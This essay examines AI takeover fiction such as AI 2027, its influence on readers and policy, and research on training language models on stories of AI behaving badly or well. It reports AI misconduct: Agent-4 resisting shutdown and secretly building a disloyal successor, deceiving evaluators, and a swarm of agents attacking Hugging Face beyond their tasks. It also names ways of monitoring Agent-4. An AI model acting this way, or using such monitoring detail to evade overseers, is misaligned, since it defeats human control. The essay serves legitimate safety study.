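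Yudkowsky has since written takeover stories, including "That Alien Message" and, with Soares, the story of Sable, but he presents them as illustrations. Readers may still take them as evidence. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, Harms recalls telling someone at a party that the Disney company didn't own Disney World, because he had read it in a science fiction novel. He adds that people tend to find a detailed claim more credible than a general one, although every added detail makes it less likely. He lists this among the reasons fiction is so persuasive, and warns that fiction can convince people of falsehoods just as well as truths.

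Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) defends fiction by distinguishing insight from evidence. A perfect reasoner would have no use for insight because it would already have thought of every possibility, but people overlook many possibilities that deserve some weight. A reader who had never considered that an AI might learn to play a villain from its training text might, after reading Gwern, give this a 2 percent chance. The story gave the reader the idea, but the reader has to base the 2 percent on what they already know about language models. Anthropic's experiments should raise that estimate, but reading ten more stories with the same plot shouldn't.

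One commenter replied to Dai that serious analysis would do this better than asking what setting would suit an entertaining story. That is often true, but analysis can skip steps that a story has to include. Gwern had to decide how HQU reaches the internet, what it does for money and why nobody stops it, and critics can challenge each of those choices. Harms had Chinese readers check *Red Heart* before publication, but a commenter still thought it absurd that Bai would have a heart-to-heart about moral philosophy with his Communist Party boss.

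Still, being able to imagine a takeover is only weak evidence that one could happen, since people can also imagine time travel. It would be more informative if good writers repeatedly tried to describe a takeover and always needed some miraculous technology. Gwern's tiny machines and Prime Intellect's control of matter support the sceptics here. *Friendship is Optimal* also uses advanced technology, but CelestAI gets most people's agreement by understanding them well.

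Some sceptics go further and dismiss the fear of AI because of where it came from. *Noosphere89's Shortform* claimed that many people on LessWrong had learned to fear AI from fan fiction such as Iceman's, and that their arguments were therefore essentially worthless. Others denied this, and one person who expects disaster had avoided reading a famous example of such fiction. Noosphere89 then said he might weaken the claim. Even if it were true, it would not show that the arguments are wrong, only why people first took an interest in them.

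Harms advises writers to draw attention to what they don't know, so that readers think about a question before the plot answers it. Gwern does this at the most doubtful point in his story, when HQU suddenly improves. He offers half a dozen possible causes, from a hidden bug to luck, and never says which is right.

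## What detailed stories do to readers, policy and AI systems

A novelist writing about AI takeover may be satisfied if readers think harder about one idea. The AI Futures Project also wanted readers of *AI 2027* to argue with it, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The journalist Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, thinks the power of such documents is bad for the world. Pearl once published a book of hypothetical scenarios and told readers not to base decisions on it, but they still said it had scared them and asked for advice.

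### What critics can do with a story

The best argument for *AI 2027* is that it was detailed enough to attract good criticism. Buterin asked why nobody's defences improve in the scenario while the leading AI becomes almost godlike. Kokotajlo later realised that Agent-4 would probably have resisted being shut down, and Veld wrote a version in which it does. Nobody could have found that mistake in a general warning about losing control of AI, because such a warning doesn't describe what the AI does when people try to shut it down.

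Titotal's criticism is a weaker example because it concerned the forecasting model, not the plot. The group could have published the model without a story, but far fewer people would have heard of it, and perhaps nobody would have taken the time to reconstruct it from its code.

The story also gave the AI Futures Project predictions to check. Between the end of December 2025 and mid-August 2026, it published a new forecasting model, a correction of press reports, grades for its predictions and two updates to its dates, which moved both earlier and later. Pearl argues that speculative writers start from an apocalypse and work backwards, leaving out whatever would prevent it. This is less true of *AI 2027*, which the group wrote forwards from the present, although writers who expect a disaster may still favour steps that lead to one.

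### Attention and influence

According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks. Rodriguez and Cox later put its readership in the millions. A video version by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025, though its makers had expected only 15,000 to 50,000. The subject probably helped as much as the filming did, since a BBC video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well, and one YouTuber's video on the topic did about eight times as well as her average.

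The 80,000 Hours video cost about $160,000, including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours, so each hour cost about 11 cents. The makers have no good data on who watched or whether anyone acted differently afterwards. They guess that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading their website, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33.

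The story's best-known reader is US Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. He had evidently thought about the problem, but this doesn't show that the story changed his views or the administration's policy. In November 2026, according to Bloomberg, President Trump still opposed robust regulation.

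Earlier stories have reached leaders too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among films that made the public care about an issue. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader who also wanted a treaty, so it is hard to say how much the film contributed.

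Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 and published his spoken statement two days later (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The statement never mentions *AI 2027*. It relies mostly on a real incident in which about a thousand AI agents calling themselves the Swarm attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents knew that this was outside their assigned tasks. Kokotajlo warned that companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger, and put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He asked AI companies to be much more open and suggested that they cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from about half to, for example, 10 percent.

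Much of the reasoning comes straight from the story, including the fear that people will depend on explanations written by the AI systems they are supposed to be checking. The ideas reached the Senate with real events to support them. The fame of *AI 2027* may have helped Kokotajlo get the invitation. He had also worked at OpenAI and resigned partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, which gave senators another reason to listen.

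The evidence of influence is better for some scenarios that aren't about takeover. Pearl cites a Guardian report that members of the European Parliament had read *Europe 2031*, in which Europe falls hopelessly behind in AI, and that the story had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story about white-collar unemployment, made share prices dip. Investors can sell shares the same afternoon they read a story, but readers of *AI 2027* would need a government or an AI company to act.

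*AI 2027* has had some influence on specialists. The Canadian report on superintelligence cites it, and people with government experience have played games based on it. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have told Kokotajlo that the scenario doesn't feel so wild. Security experts at the leading companies assume China has probably already got into their networks, much as it does in the story. But these researchers and security experts may simply have recognised in the scenario what they already saw at work.

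Opinion polls don't show whether stories make people fear AI either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reports on a survey of American officials' fears of losing control of AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, cite a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Neither source links these fears to stories. People also had other reasons to worry, since by September 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies and the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

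### Experiments on readers

Randomly assigning what people read makes it possible to separate a text's effect from its readers' existing beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this across three studies with 10,800 people in America and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about its present harms, headlines about its benefits, or no headlines. In two of the three studies, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

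Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, though many critics say that talk of extinction does. Their readers stayed just as worried about present harms and still thought them more likely than catastrophe. This is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers, but governments have limited time and money and might still neglect one danger for another.

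In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had AI experts each read one of four longer texts, including a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The experts rated an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell as the most convincing.

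Only 87 people got as far as the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Experts' answers differed by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, as measured by the standard deviation. The difference between two groups' average answers would then be uncertain by about

1.96 × 1.2 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.7 points

in either direction. Field could reduce this uncertainty by comparing the same people before and after, but could still easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

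Forecasting an early date may not persuade people much. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment in which telling people that automation might come soon hardly changed their expectations about it.

A more personal story can make a danger feel closer without changing what people want done about it. In experiments on science funding and satellite security, *The As-If Machine* (2026) had an AI system help people write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with an expert's short story on the same subject, these stories made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy attitudes was 0.54 for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. Comparisons with people who wrote about something unrelated suggest that the expert's story made the risks feel about half a standard deviation closer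 but barely affected policy attitudes. If the same is true of takeover stories, *AI 2027* could frighten readers without making their opinions about regulation any firmer.

None of these experiments used a complete takeover scenario. In a better test, researchers would give some people *AI 2027* to read, others the same argument without characters or dates, and the rest something unrelated. They would then ask all the participants how likely they think takeover is and which policies they support, and repeat the questions several months later.

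### Detail that makes a story seem likelier

A longer story has more ways to be wrong, but it can feel more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken woman who had campaigned against discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

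Experts make the same mistake about the future. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The second group's average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.47 percent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 percent, even though requiring a second event can't make an outcome more likely.

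The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, and a takeover scenario gives readers many reasons to expect a takeover. Readers who raise their estimates may be partly justified. If someone can't imagine how an AI company could lose control of its model, a believable example is a good reason to raise their estimate for takeover in general. But it is a mistake to think a takeover by Agent-4 is more likely than a takeover by any AI at all.

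Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of people gave the second figure as higher. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 percent did. Scenario writers could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 futures and say in how many AI takes over, and then in how many of those it does so in the way described. Few readers would then give a larger number for the second question.

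### The cost of a missed date

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for an AI disaster. The Guardian ran a headline about an expert who "delays timeline" for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the Daily Mirror promised in its headline to reveal exactly how long was left. On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in the coverage. Some articles compared the most likely year with other kinds of date and implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some headlines gave a date for the end of humanity, although the forecasts were about when AI would reach certain abilities. Even in *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't kill people until mid-2030.

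The group accepted that it had made mistakes easier to make by not displaying its old medians prominently. It also changed its forecasting website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first instead of Lifland's. In November 2025, it had already added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

The January correction included a history of both men's forecasts, partly reconstructed from old comments. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. It reached 2027 in late 2022, then slipped to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Over eight years it had moved about 39 years earlier, but the newspapers focused on the latest delay of three or four years. A sceptic could also take the history as a reason to distrust any date that moves so much. By August the forecasts had moved earlier again, so the headlines about a delay were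 out of date.

A title that names a single year will often be wrong even if the forecast behind it is good. If the most likely year has a 20 percent chance, there is an 80 percent chance that the event will happen in another year or never. The group had considered calling the story *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, but its web address would still have included 2027. One reader defended the final title, arguing that no alternative would have attracted as much attention.

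Nobody has measured how much trust the group has lost or may lose over the date. Publishing probabilities and grades helps with readers who look them up, but people who know only the title will judge the scenario at the end of 2027.

### Whether stories about a race encourage one

The race in *AI 2027* ends badly for both countries, but readers could conclude that America needs a bigger lead. People who had followed the scenario's reception disagreed about Vance's answer on China. One argued that policymakers will never choose pausing over beating China. Another thought it was a remarkable success that a Vice President had even considered a pause. *AI 2027* didn't start the race, since American officials had already been competing with China over technology for a decade.

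A story can have both effects on the same person. Suppose an official would support a pause as long as the chance that China would pause too was at least 60 percent. *AI 2027* might convince this official that racing is extremely dangerous and lower that threshold to 50 percent. But if its portrayal of China also lowered the official's estimate of that chance from 65 to 45 percent, the official would go from supporting a pause to opposing one.

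It is unknown whether this has happened to anyone. Some commenters on the 80,000 Hours video disliked its focus on America and China, so at least some viewers resisted that framing. Hashim and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by writing that whoever wins AI wins, but nothing suggests that he got this idea from a scenario.

The AI Futures Project has since given more attention to ways out of the race. *AI 2040* describes a deal with China in detail. Kokotajlo's spoken statement to the Senate didn't mention China and instead described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which the American government could slow down without anyone else's agreement. Researchers could test whether the choice of rival affects officials' decisions by giving them versions of a scenario with different rivals and asking what they would do about a warning like the one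 about Agent-4.

### Ideas for people who mean harm

Public warnings have given dangerous people ideas before. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) calls the risk of drawing attention to an already public idea an attention hazard, as distinct from a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.

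Takeover stories seldom contain dangerous technical details. *AI 2027* gives no recipe for its biological weapons, and the plot doesn't need one. Vitalik Buterin could still work out which defences might stop the attack. Writers can therefore leave such details out and lose very little.

Drawing attention to an idea is harder to avoid. A reader of the *Rogue Replication Timeline* might decide to give an AI agent some money and let it act unsupervised. But people had already thought of similar things. In April 2023 an anonymous user told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it managed little more than web searches and posts on Twitter. A modern agent given the same instruction could do far more damage.

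An early story about an idea this obvious probably helps defenders more than attackers, because cloud companies would need time to start checking who rents their computers, while an attacker with a capable model could begin the same day. This might not hold for a story that described an unfamiliar weakness before anyone could fix it.

### AI systems that learn from takeover stories

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including stories about AI turning against people. In a 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner argued that models might learn to behave like the AI described in such text. He suggested removing some of these documents, adding more text about AI behaving well, or labelling documents so that a model could learn about bad AI without imitating it.

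*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the first controlled test of this idea. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary internet text. Another was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent beings, which affected about 9 percent of documents. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

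The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One question came from the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. The model has to choose between designing a successor that follows its developers' goals and one that only appears to. For about a third of the questions, the researchers wrote no matching training documents, to test whether what the models had learned carried over to those questions.

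| What the model read | Misaligned choices on questions with matching documents | On the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary discussion of AI made the models' choices worse. Adding more bad examples had a small effect, which didn't carry over to the other questions. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the figures of 45 and 51 percent may partly reflect confusion. Good examples had a much larger effect than either filtering or bad examples.

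A single scenario is a tiny part of all this text. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, equivalent to nearly 140,000 long scenarios of 40,000 tokens each. But people copy and discuss popular stories. Tice and colleagues also don't know whether a larger model would need more examples or the same number.

Developers also train a model further before releasing it. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same later training in conversation and safety, and the benefit of the good examples remained. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with added good examples made the misaligned choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that later training discouraged. But in some versions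 where the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, the harm persisted.

Good examples also worked when the researchers added them late. When about 500 million tokens of them were added in the last 1 percent of that first stage, the model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time after the later training, compared with 13.2 percent when they were included from the start. A company could therefore try this without training a model from scratch. The models trained with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

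Filtering may work less well than adding good examples because the filtered model has read very little about AIs choosing whether to do harm. In many of the added documents, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. Once the good examples had been added, filtering brought little further benefit. Anthropic's experiments with stories about well-behaved AI also suggest that companies can improve a model by adding text. Takeover scenarios can include scenes of an AI behaving well. In Veld's story, Elara-3 receives a secret offer from two misaligned systems and reports it to the White House.

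These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the later training didn't include the extensive reinforcement learning that leading companies use. A low score would also mean less for a model capable of deception, such as Agent-4, which would give the right answer to the question about its successor and then build the disloyal version.

Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it is being watched, which may be another reason to filter some passages. *AI 2027* describes several ways of catching Agent-4, including adding noise to its network and comparing the answers of isolated copies. A company could remove such passages from its training data while the story stayed online for human readers.
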